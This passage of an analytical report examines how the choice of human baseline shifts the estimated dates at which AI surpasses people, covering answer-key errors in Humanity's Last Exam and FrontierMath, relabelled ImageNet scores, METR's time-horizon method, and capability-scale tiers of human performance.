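FutureHouse blames the incentives under which the organisers collected the questions. The organisers wanted an exam that AI would fail, so they kept only questions that leading models got wrong, which raises the share of questions with wrong keys. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. Of every 100 submissions, 95 are sound, and only 19 of those survive the filter. Almost all of the five faulty ones survive, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.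 The error rate among the survivors is 5 in 24, or about 21%. If the models could answer 90% of the sound questions, it would be about 34%. Any benchmark that selects questions by AI failure has the same problem, and it gets worse as models improve.

Nobody has published a measured human score for Humanity's Last Exam, so nobody can date when AI passes human performance on it. Any claim that AI has passed human experts on the exam relies on an assumed human score. Even if somebody measured specialists' true accuracy on the corrected chemistry and biology questions, it would not be a fair baseline for AI scores on the original exam.

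### FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Before 2026, Epoch AI had believed that FrontierMath's answer key was fairly clean. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI had reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20.

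*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the corrected version, released on 12 June after human review, addresses errors in 42% of problems. The changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 147 of the original 350. Of these, 128 were in the main set, Tiers 1 to 3, and 19 were in the hardest tier. This error rate is about eight times the earlier estimate, which suggests that a reviewer can approve a hard problem without noticing a flaw that only a full solution would expose.

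Using AI in the review introduces its own bias. A model is likely to flag a problem when its own answer differs from the key, and to miss an error when it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. Corrections found this way tend to raise machine scores. Human reviewers can reject false flags, but they cannot catch errors that were never flagged.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives the team scores from 2025, which were marked with the old answer key, and the changelog for the new version mentions no new human scores. If a third of the 23 competition problems had wrong entries in the old key and no team matched one, the average team's score would rise from 19% to about 28%, and the share of problems solved by at least one team would rise from 35% to about 52%. o4-mini's score would rise from 22% to 33% and stay between them. Epoch AI's 2025 comparison still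 holds because it used the same key for the teams and the model.

It is hard to tell how many of the 23 problems were faulty. Fifteen went unsolved by all eight teams and o4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five as o4-mini. An unsolved problem may have a wrong answer key, or it may be a sound research-level problem that people had less than five hours to attempt.

Later comparisons are less secure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, with Anthropic's Fable 5 in the lead. Scores on the new version shouldn't be compared with the old human figures, because the correction raises only the AI scores and so makes AI appear to pass humans earlier than it did. The baseline most at risk is the reweighted pooled score of 52%, which the best model narrowly missed on the old key in March 2026. If a third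 of the old entries were wrong, the 52% could rise to as much as 78%. At the pace of the preceding winter, when the best single run rose from 29% to 50% in five months, the crossing would then come about four months later than a date based on the new AI scores and the old human score.

If Epoch AI kept the teams' submitted answers, someone could re-mark them against the corrected key without holding another competition, at least for problems whose wording did not change.

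### People and machines on the same corrected key

ImageNet is the clearest case in which researchers corrected the answer key and then tested people and machines against it. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) replaced the single label per photograph with a list of every acceptable label. They collected the predictions of 72 models on 40,683 images, and three of the researchers judged all 182,597 distinct predictions right or wrong. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the images from the original benchmark.

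Five people then labelled 2,000 images, making one guess per image. Half the images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers had built by the same procedure. The five people had trained on separate images, could consult 100 example photographs per category, and had written a guide to the differences between similar categories. They spent a median of 26 seconds per image.

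After the test, all five reviewed the human answers as well. Until then, the list of acceptable labels contained only answers that some model had given, so a person who correctly named something no model had noticed would have been marked wrong. This would have favoured the models. The reviewers could not see which answers were their own, and model predictions were mixed in. They added labels to 531 of the 2,000 images.

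| Person or model | ImageNet | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 98.8% | 94.8% |
| Best model (FixRes) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 89.6% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 97.0% | 91.1% |

Models beat Karpathy's error rate in February 2015, but on this answer key, Shankar and colleagues found that all five labellers scored three to nine points higher than the models of early 2015. The best model of 2020 scored higher than labellers A and B, and was statistically indistinguishable from C and D. Its difference from E was significant, though only narrowly, in a test that compares answers image by image (p = 0.037). With the median labeller as the baseline, the date at which models passed humans moves from 2015 to 2020 at the earliest.

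The corrected answer key is only one reason for the five-year delay. The original contest allowed five guesses per photograph, and models' accuracy was typically 7.4 percentage points higher by that measure than with one guess on the corrected key. The labellers had also trained longer than Karpathy. Nobody has separated these effects, so the whole delay can't be attributed to faulty labels.

The human scores may also be somewhat too high. The labellers wrote both the paper and the answer key used to mark them. A, B and C had seen the test images during the first review, though at least six months before the test. D and E had not seen them and still beat the best model, so memory of the images cannot explain the result.

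The date also depends on which images are counted. People's mistakes were concentrated on animals, especially the 118 dog breeds. On photographs of objects, all five labellers beat the best model, including on ImageNetV2. A baseline restricted to objects would therefore put the date at which AI passed each labeller after 2020.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that the best models had reached about 97% on a multi-label version of ImageNet by 2022, which would put them roughly level with labeller E's 97.3%. Experts reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models and found that nearly half were not mistakes, while 40% were obvious errors to a human eye. Counting half of a 3% error rate as correct would raise a model's score to about 98.5%, more than a point above E's. But E's remaining errors did not get the same review, and some of them may have been correct, so this comparison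 would again set a machine marked on a newer key against a person marked on an older one. E's answers would have to be marked again to show whether machines passed the best labeller in 2022 or later.

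## Human working time as the baseline

On ImageNet, people and machines labelled the same photographs, and the crossing date depended on which scored higher. METR, a non-profit group that tests what AI systems can do, instead times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and describes each AI model by the length of task it can complete. Because task length is measured in human working time, timing faster people shortens every model's result. ARC-AGI-3 also measures human effort, but it counts moves and turns the comparison into a score.

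### From success rates to a length of task

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They give each task a length t, the time a skilled person typically needs for it. An AI model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. They then look for the two numbers, h and β, that best fit the model's results on all the tasks:

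p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The parameter β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds in 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, and the model may finish that task in much less than two hours. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that AI agents are several times as fast as people on tasks the agents complete.

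The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Over that period, Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon doubled every 207 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A crossing date on this scale is when the longest horizon reaches a chosen length, such as an eight-hour day or a 167-hour working month.

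### The people METR timed

The 2025 paper uses more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Most participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR paid them a bonus for succeeding and another for beating other people's times. It timed its own employees on the 66 shortest tasks, which take between one and 30 seconds.

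Of the 169 tasks, 148 had human times, and researchers estimated the length of the other 21. A few research-engineering tasks have a fixed length of eight hours. People worked on those for about that long, and a model had to reach their average score.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the measure rests on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The sample is unrepresentative. Kwa and colleagues think their contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, who would have taken longer and so given every model a longer horizon. In a January list of the method's limits, METR (2026) notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, which would give every model a shorter horizon. But using a different group would not change the doubling time, provided that the group was faster or slower by the same factor on short and long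 tasks.

### Leaving out the failures

METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and one very slow person affects it less than an ordinary average. Excluding the 66 shortest tasks, 286 of the 558 attempts succeeded, so METR leaves out almost half of the attempts.

Averaging only the successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed the longest are the most likely to give up. Suppose four people would need 2, 3, 8 and 12 hours for a task, and the two slowest quit after four hours. The geometric mean of the two successful times is about 2.4 hours, but for all four people it would have been 4.9 hours. If every task's length were underestimated by this factor of two, every model's horizon would be too, and AI would appear to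 reach a given length one doubling time later than it did.

Kwa and colleagues expect the bias from leaving out failed attempts to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They might therefore be underestimating the pace of progress as well as its level. They left failures out because many had causes that don't apply to a machine. Some people got bored or lacked the right expertise, and the pay encouraged people to abandon hard tasks for easier ones.

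*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the failed attempts included. The horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### Contractors and maintainers

How well people know a project can change the baseline far more than the treatment of failures does. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real jobs from METR's own software and compared the maintainers, who had built it, with contractors who had never seen it. The contractors came from the same pool METR used for its other timings.

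The paper gives times for both groups on four jobs. Three took a maintainer five minutes each and took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version needed changes before METR could use it. The contractors therefore took about 5.7 to 18.6 times as long. Four jobs is a very small sample, and when a maintainer takes only five minutes, a difference of one minute changes the ratio a lot.

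The contractors' times were the better guide to what AI could do. One of the five-minute jobs was to write simple comments in ten files, and three AI models failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. That would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 93-minute one, as it was for the contractors, because the best of the three models, OpenAI's o1, had a horizon of 39 minutes. This is a good reason to measure tasks by how long they take people new to the project. METR accordingly advises readers to picture a new hire or a freelancer when they see a two-hour horizon. METR's horizons are too long for a company deciding whether to give a job to an AI or to the engineer who wrote the code.

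### The logarithmic shift rule

If the baseline person is replaced by someone k times faster, every t in the formula becomes t/k. The model's successes and failures don't change, so the curve fits them exactly as well as before when h is also divided by k. Every horizon therefore shrinks by a factor of k.

If the longest horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D days, then after T days it is

H(T) = H₀ × 2^(T/D)

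It reaches a chosen length L when T = D × log₂(L/H₀). On the faster person's scale the starting point is H₀/k, so the time needed is D × log₂(kL/H₀). The difference between the two is

ΔT = D × log₂(k)

This is the slope rule for scores applied to a quantity that grows by doubling. The shift does not depend on L, so the dates for reaching an eight-hour horizon and a one-month horizon move by the same number of days.

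With k = 5, log₂(k) is about 2.32, so the date moves by 304 days (ten months) if the doubling time is 131 days, and by 481 days (about 16 months) if it is 207 days. For the largest factor in the paper, 18.6, log₂(k) is about 4.22.

| How much faster the chosen person is | Delay if horizons double every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
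| 5 times | 7 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 18.6 times | 12 months | 18 months | 29 months |

Even using a person almost 19 times faster as the baseline delays the date by only a year to two and a half years, because the length of tasks AI can complete doubles so quickly. Smaller choices barely change the date. METR estimates that using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would make task times about 25% longer, which would bring dates forward by six weeks if AI's task length doubles every 131 days.

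The 2025 paper contains two figures that could serve as its contractors' time horizon. One is about eight hours, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The other is about 1.5 hours, which Kwa and colleagues got by fitting the formula they used for the models to the contractors' own successes and failures. They consider this figure artificially low because so many people gave up early. At a doubling time of 131 days, AI should need a little over ten months to get from 1.5 hours to eight.

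On METR's measure, the released version of o3 passed 1.5 hours in April 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, measured at 12 hours, had passed eight by February 2026, about ten months later. The second date is uncertain because METR (2026) reported in March that Opus 4.6 falls to just over seven hours when publicly available tasks are excluded. In that case, the first model past eight hours may have been Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its results in May.

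The dates for a working month, or 167 hours, are still guesses. If horizons kept doubling every 131 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, AI would reach that length in mid-2027 on the contractors' scale, in spring 2028 on the scale of someone five times faster, and around the end of 2028 on the scale of someone 18.6 times faster.

### When the factor changes with the task

All of these shifts depend on k being the same for tasks of every length. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers cannot show whether it is, because the four jobs were all short for the maintainers. There is good reason to doubt that k is constant, because Kwa and colleagues found that on tasks that take people 5 to 15 minutes, contractors often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

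Suppose a newcomer needs an hour to get oriented and then works as fast as a maintainer. A job that takes the maintainer five minutes takes the newcomer 65, so k is 13. On an eight-hour job, k is 1.125, and the rule gives a delay of 22 days at the 131-day pace. On a month-long job, the delay is about one day. But orientation can take much longer on a big project, and Kwa and colleagues note that new engineers often need weeks before they are useful. If a month-long job requires another month of learning the code, k is 2 and the delay is a full doubling time. The rule should use the k for jobs of the length in question, but nobody has measured k for long tasks.

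The nearest evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors attempted six of the fixes without that preparation. They averaged 33 minutes on four fixes from the shortest category, eight times the estimate of about four minutes. The two longer fixes took them an average of 132 minutes, close to the estimate of 120.

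If k shrinks like this as tasks get longer, changing the person who sets the baseline also changes the doubling time. Weak models can do only short tasks, so using the familiar engineer's times removes most of their horizon but little of a strong model's. The horizon therefore starts lower and grows faster. On SWE-bench Verified it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' short estimates for easy repairs may explain the difference, though the tasks also differ.

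A change in the doubling time affects a forecast much more than a constant factor in the horizon does. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving o1's horizon would delay the one-month mark by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. ErnestScribbler describes one way METR's data could give the wrong doubling time. If the stronger contractors tended to take the harder tasks, long tasks would look too short compared with easy ones, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's figures indicate. The available data were not enough to determine whether this happened.

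Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed any smooth relation between human time and difficulty for AI, and found it nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks are only slightly harder for AI than three-minute ones, so raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. If choosing a different person as the baseline moved a threshold within the flat range, the date would shift by less than the rule gives. For single tasks the relation can even reverse. When Kwa and colleagues scrambled the file names in a search task and made its question vaguer, people's time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%.

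### Few timings for the longest tasks

The best models now succeed on most of METR's short tasks, so their horizons depend mainly on long ones, and METR has timed people on very few of those. Its January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31. The previous suite had 14 tasks that long, and METR had measured human times for six of them.

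For the other 26 tasks, the human time is an estimate. METR compared estimates with later timings on tasks that had both and found that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Single timings are only a little more accurate, with 80% within a factor of three. Random errors partly cancel across tasks, but the tasks with the highest estimates are likely to have been overestimated. METR's rough correction for this would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, which would move dates two to three months later at the 131-day pace. Including failed attempts would move dates earlier by a similar amount.

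A shared error in the time estimates for long tasks would also distort the trend. METR's estimates for models released in 2025 rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or 2.4 doublings. If the long tasks took people half as long as METR assumes, and this halved only the later figure, the rise would be only 1.4 doublings and the doubling time for that year would be 70% longer. METR acknowledges in its list of limits that such an error could have led it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

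METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and quotes METR's description of measurements in this range as "unstable and less meaningful". Mythos Preview was the first model to score in this range. One wrong estimate among those five tasks could noticeably change its result, so a maintainer's figure calculated by dividing that result by k would mean little.

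In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Measuring those times directly by having three people each do the same month-long task would take about 500 hours of work per task, a fifth of all the human work behind the 2025 paper.

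## Placing kinds of people on one capability scale

METR's time horizon mostly covers software tasks and requires timing people on each one. A method published in December 2025 needs only benchmark scores to put AI models on a single scale, even if they took different tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has since added groups of people to that scale to estimate when AI passed each group on many benchmarks combined.

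### The Rosetta Stone curve

Two AI models are hard to compare if they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link the tests through the models that took more than one of them. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They give each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

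score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the logistic curve again, with capability in place of time. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 1.5 scores 27%, one with 2.5 scores 73%, and one with 3.5 scores 95%.

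A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fixed both with WinoGrande, a test of common sense. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the capability of the best models available rises by about 0.55 units a year.

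Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets GPT-5 at 150. A single number summarises a model only roughly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. The six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress at the frontier's rate since September 2024, which Epoch AI measures as 14 points a year. A comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that the index had no human baseline at its launch.

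### Groups of people entered as models

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab supplied human baselines in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. The lab sorted published human scores into tiers and entered each tier as if it were another AI model.

| Tier | Capability | Human scores behind it | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% | December 2022 |
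| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4%, GSM8K 96.8% | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | none given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% | October 2027 (forecast) |

ScienceQA and GSM8K contain school-level science and mathematics questions, OSWorld consists of tasks on an ordinary computer, and GeoBench uses images. The lab also lists a score of 79.7% for average humans on TriviaQA, but says it removed that benchmark.

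To get the dates, the lab fitted a straight line to the capabilities of the three best models at each point in time and read off when the line reaches each tier. The four dates imply that the line rises by about 0.82 units a year, so an error of 0.1 units in a tier moves its date by about six weeks. The same line reaches the committee's level in November 2025.

A straight line smooths over the steps in the frontier. The skilled generalist sits just below Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024. GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, is only 0.07 units below Claude 3 Opus on Ho and colleagues' original scale. If the skilled generalist tier were slightly lower, the line would give a date about a month earlier, but the first model to pass the tier could be GPT-4, a year earlier.

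The lab's numbers are also in different units from the originals, because the lab dropped WinoGrande and used ScienceQA to set the zero point instead. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation reaches 4.4 in October 2028. Someone who looked up the lab's 4.53 on that extrapolation would wrongly conclude that top performers stay ahead until early 2029.

### Why average people came out above experts

The lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks from its main analysis, all of which it describes as easy for people and hard for AI. They include ARC-AGI and two common-sense tests, WinoGrande and HellaSwag. When the lab included all eight, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

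This happens because each group took different tests. Suppose AI models find a common-sense test harder than a science test, so the fit gives the tests difficulties of 3 and 2, both with a slope of 2. Average people take only the common-sense test and score 92%. Solving the formula for capability gives 3 + ln(0.92/0.08)/2, or about 4.2. Experts take only the science test and score 81%, which gives 2 + ln(0.81/0.19)/2, or about 2.7. The experts come out about 1.5 units lower, although they would presumably have done at least as well as average people on the common-sense test.

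If both groups took both tests, the experts would rank higher, but a single capability number would still fit neither group well, because people and AI models find different tests hard. Experts who scored 98% on the common-sense test would need a capability of about 4.9 to match that result and 2.7 to match their result on the other test.

To fill gaps in the human data, the lab assumed that skilled generalists and experts would score 100% on any benchmark where average humans scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human. This supports the explanation that missing data caused most of the problem, but assumed scores can't be used to measure how far apart the groups are. The average human still ranked too high, probably because the lab had no scores for average people on the hardest tests.

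Leaving out the eight benchmarks makes sense for a claim about technical and scientific questions, and the lab limits its main claim to those. But it changes the date a lot. With all the benchmarks included, AI passes domain experts before it passes average humans. If the experts' date stayed near May 2025, the average human's would move from 2022 to after May 2025, a delay of at least two and a half years. Crossing dates on single benchmarks vary even more, from September 2020 (crowd workers on MMLU) to February 2026 (the average test-taker on ARC-AGI-2).

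### What the names of the tiers hide

The lab acknowledges that most of its groups have only two to four data points. Ho and colleagues exclude AI models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Of the five human tiers, only the skilled generalist would meet that standard, and its four scores come from four different sets of people.

The lab defines skilled generalists as people with advanced education outside the subject of the test. The MATH score comes from one doctoral student in computer science, whose true accuracy could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, those two accuracies correspond to capabilities 0.86 units apart, which is about a year on the lab's line. The tier's other three scores reduce the effect of this uncertainty, but they have problems too. OSWorld's participants were computer science students doing computer tasks, which are hardly outside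 their subject, although they didn't know the particular software. The GPQA score is lower than guessing would give.

The domain expert tier includes MMLU's 89.8%, an estimate based largely on the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile, whom the lab's own definitions class as top performers. The tier's other two scores come from the GPQA validators and OpenAI's recruits. Announced models had passed all three scores by December 2024, and released models had done so by April 2025, so the lab's date of May 2025 adds little to the separate benchmark results.

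A commenter on the lab's post objected that the claims could not be true in an ordinary sense, because average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The commenter thought the names obscured the simpler result that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, which METR's studies had already made obvious.

The lab replied that it had never claimed that AI could replace people at these levels. In its post, it warns that benchmarks leave out the ambiguity, social context and long iterative work of real jobs. But it defended the comparison because experts had taken these tests in limited time and done worse than the leading models.

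That defence works for GPQA but not for MMLU or PRBench Finance. The MMLU figure is an estimate and the PRBench Finance figure is an agreement rate, so neither is a score that experts achieved. The reader's complaint about the names is also fair, because "domain expert" suggests a profession, while the tier consists of three figures from two multiple-choice tests.

### The forecast for top performers

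The Policy Lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the top performer, but says the interval ignores uncertainty about where that tier belongs on the capability scale. Misplacing the tier by half a unit would move the date by about seven months, which would put it outside the interval in either direction.

The tier could easily be off by that much. One of its two scores is an olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH, a score AI passed in September 2024. Models that score above 90% on MATH should rank above someone who scores 90%, so this score can't explain why the tier is far above GPT-5, which the lab places at 2.81. The other score, from GeoBench, almost certainly raises the tier. A forecast about the best human performers therefore depends mainly on how one top player did on GeoBench. The lab mentions Fields Medal mathematicians in its definition of the tier, but its data include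 no score from one.

Difficult benchmarks add another source of error. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overstates the difficulty of the newest of these, because few models have scored well on them yet. If so, any group of people with a high score on such a benchmark would rank too high, and the forecast date for AI to pass that group would be too late.

Epoch AI's index lets us check the lab's forecast against 2026 results. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about 145 on the index and 2.54 on the lab's scale, while GPT-5 scores 150 and 2.81. So one unit on the lab's scale equals about 20 index points, which puts the top performer at about 184. The lab's forecast implies a score of about 166 in September 2026, which matches what Lee reports for GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the frontier would cover the remaining 18 points by about the end of 2027, within the lab's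 interval.

Two models are a weak basis for this conversion, but the speeds roughly agree, since 0.82 units a year corresponds to about 16 index points a year. Epoch AI also recalculates every score on the index when it adds data. Lee puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Epoch AI had it at 166 in October 2026, a difference of about seven weeks of progress.

Results on individual tests don't follow the forecast so closely. In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat every finalist at an elite programming contest, 15 months before the forecast date for AI to reach top performers. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version of FrontierMath's main set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The committee scored 35% on the original version, and a generous correction for the problem mix and errors in the answer key would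 raise that to at most 78%. On ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, the best AI score in September 2026 was still below the human panel's.

The forecast also assumes that equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the index's intervals. Stretching the upper half of the scale would not change the rank of any model or tier, or the dates of past crossings. But the trend might no longer be a straight line, and extending it would give a different date for top performers.

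### Four skills instead of one

At the end of August 2026, the lab published a revision, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*. It estimates four abilities, instead of one, for each model and each human tier, and each benchmark depends on the four to different degrees. The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks carried out step by step) and legacy question answering (older tests).

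The new method predicts held-out scores better than a single scale does, but the data are even sparser. The average model or tier has about six scores, and only 6% of the possible combinations have a result. Repeated runs of the analysis gave different answers until the lab added two assumptions. One is that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. The other is that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill, and a committee is at least as good as its members. The order of most tiers is therefore an assumption of the revised model.

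| Skill | Position in August 2026 | Later crossings forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human tier | None left |
| Agentic capabilities | Reaching the skilled generalist | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | Probably above the average human, around the skilled generalist | Domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |

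The lab makes no forecast for the older tests, because nobody has run the ones that best define that skill on current frontier models.

These results come from six of the ten runs. The other four fit the scores equally well but place the people differently. In those runs, the best models are still below the average human on fluid intelligence, and they will soon pass every tier on agentic capabilities. The data therefore don't settle whether AI has passed the average person at abstract puzzles.

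Little direct human evidence supports the top of the fluid intelligence scale. The three benchmarks that define the scale are ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual physics test called VPCT. The lab has no scores for domain experts or top performers on any of them, so it can place those tiers only through the assumed order and their results on other kinds of test.

In science, the lab reports that every model since 2023 is above the human tiers, yet no model passed the specialists on GPQA until September 2024. The discrepancy may be partly due to WMDP, a chemistry test on which specialists with doctorates scored only 43%. The lab says that these benchmarks reward broad recall more than the ability to do research.

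Some human baselines also changed tier between the two versions. The olympiad medallist moved from top performer to domain expert, and MMLU's 89.8% moved from domain expert to "high school top performer", even though that estimate draws on medical licensing candidates. The top performer tier now consists of the GeoBench player and the best raters on BIG-Bench Hard, a general reasoning test.

Perfect scores also cause trouble, because no finite capability gives exactly 100% on a logistic curve. A researcher may have to replace 100% with something slightly lower. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, entering 99.9% instead of 99% raises the implied capability by 2.3 units. The lab enters the perfect score of three volunteers on VPCT as 99.9%. Epoch AI has adopted a Bayesian method for its own index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes this method as giving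 better-justified estimates of uncertainty, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the results also depend on the value that replaces 100%.

### One sample of people on the same tasks

In a March 2026 proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues suggest collecting new human data instead of combining old scores. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI systems, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The tasks would be private and cover ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. An independent group would check them. For each faculty, researchers would report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms.

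This would remove the main fault in the Policy Lab's scale. Everyone would take the same set of tests, so average people could not rank above experts because they took an easier set. Researchers would no longer need to decide whether a doctoral student counts as a "skilled generalist", because the median would come from the sample. A system's percentile would also stay the same however the score scale was stretched.

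The proposal also sets a stricter standard for passing the average human by requiring a system to be above the median on all ten faculties. The crossing date is then the date when the system passes the median on the last of the ten. A system at the 95th percentile on nine faculties and the 30th on attention would not yet have passed the average human.

The choice of reference population still affects the result, as it did on the bar exam. A system that outperforms 60% of all adults, including all of the 20% who have no upper secondary education, would fall to the median if that 20% were excluded.

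The proposal has not yet produced any dates for AI passing human performance. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They are still working with academics on new tests.

A representative sample would also give little information about top experts. If one adult in 1,000 had a doctorate in physics, a sample of 1,000 adults would have a 37% chance of including none. The 99th percentile would depend on about ten people. If ten of the 1,000 outperformed a system, its true position could be anywhere from about the 98.2nd to the 99.5th percentile. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, and that a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny.

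That threshold is also a composite, like MMLU's expert. The people at the 99th percentile in memory are mostly different from those at the 99th percentile in social cognition, and perhaps nobody in the sample would reach that level on all ten abilities. AI could therefore match the best individual in the sample long before it met the threshold.

Researchers could also give the same tasks to a separate group of specialists. The Policy Lab asks for something similar, with experts taking easy tests and average people taking hard ones. This would connect the top of the scale to the middle, but researchers would again have to decide who counts as an expert, and a faculty such as attention has no obvious profession to recruit from.
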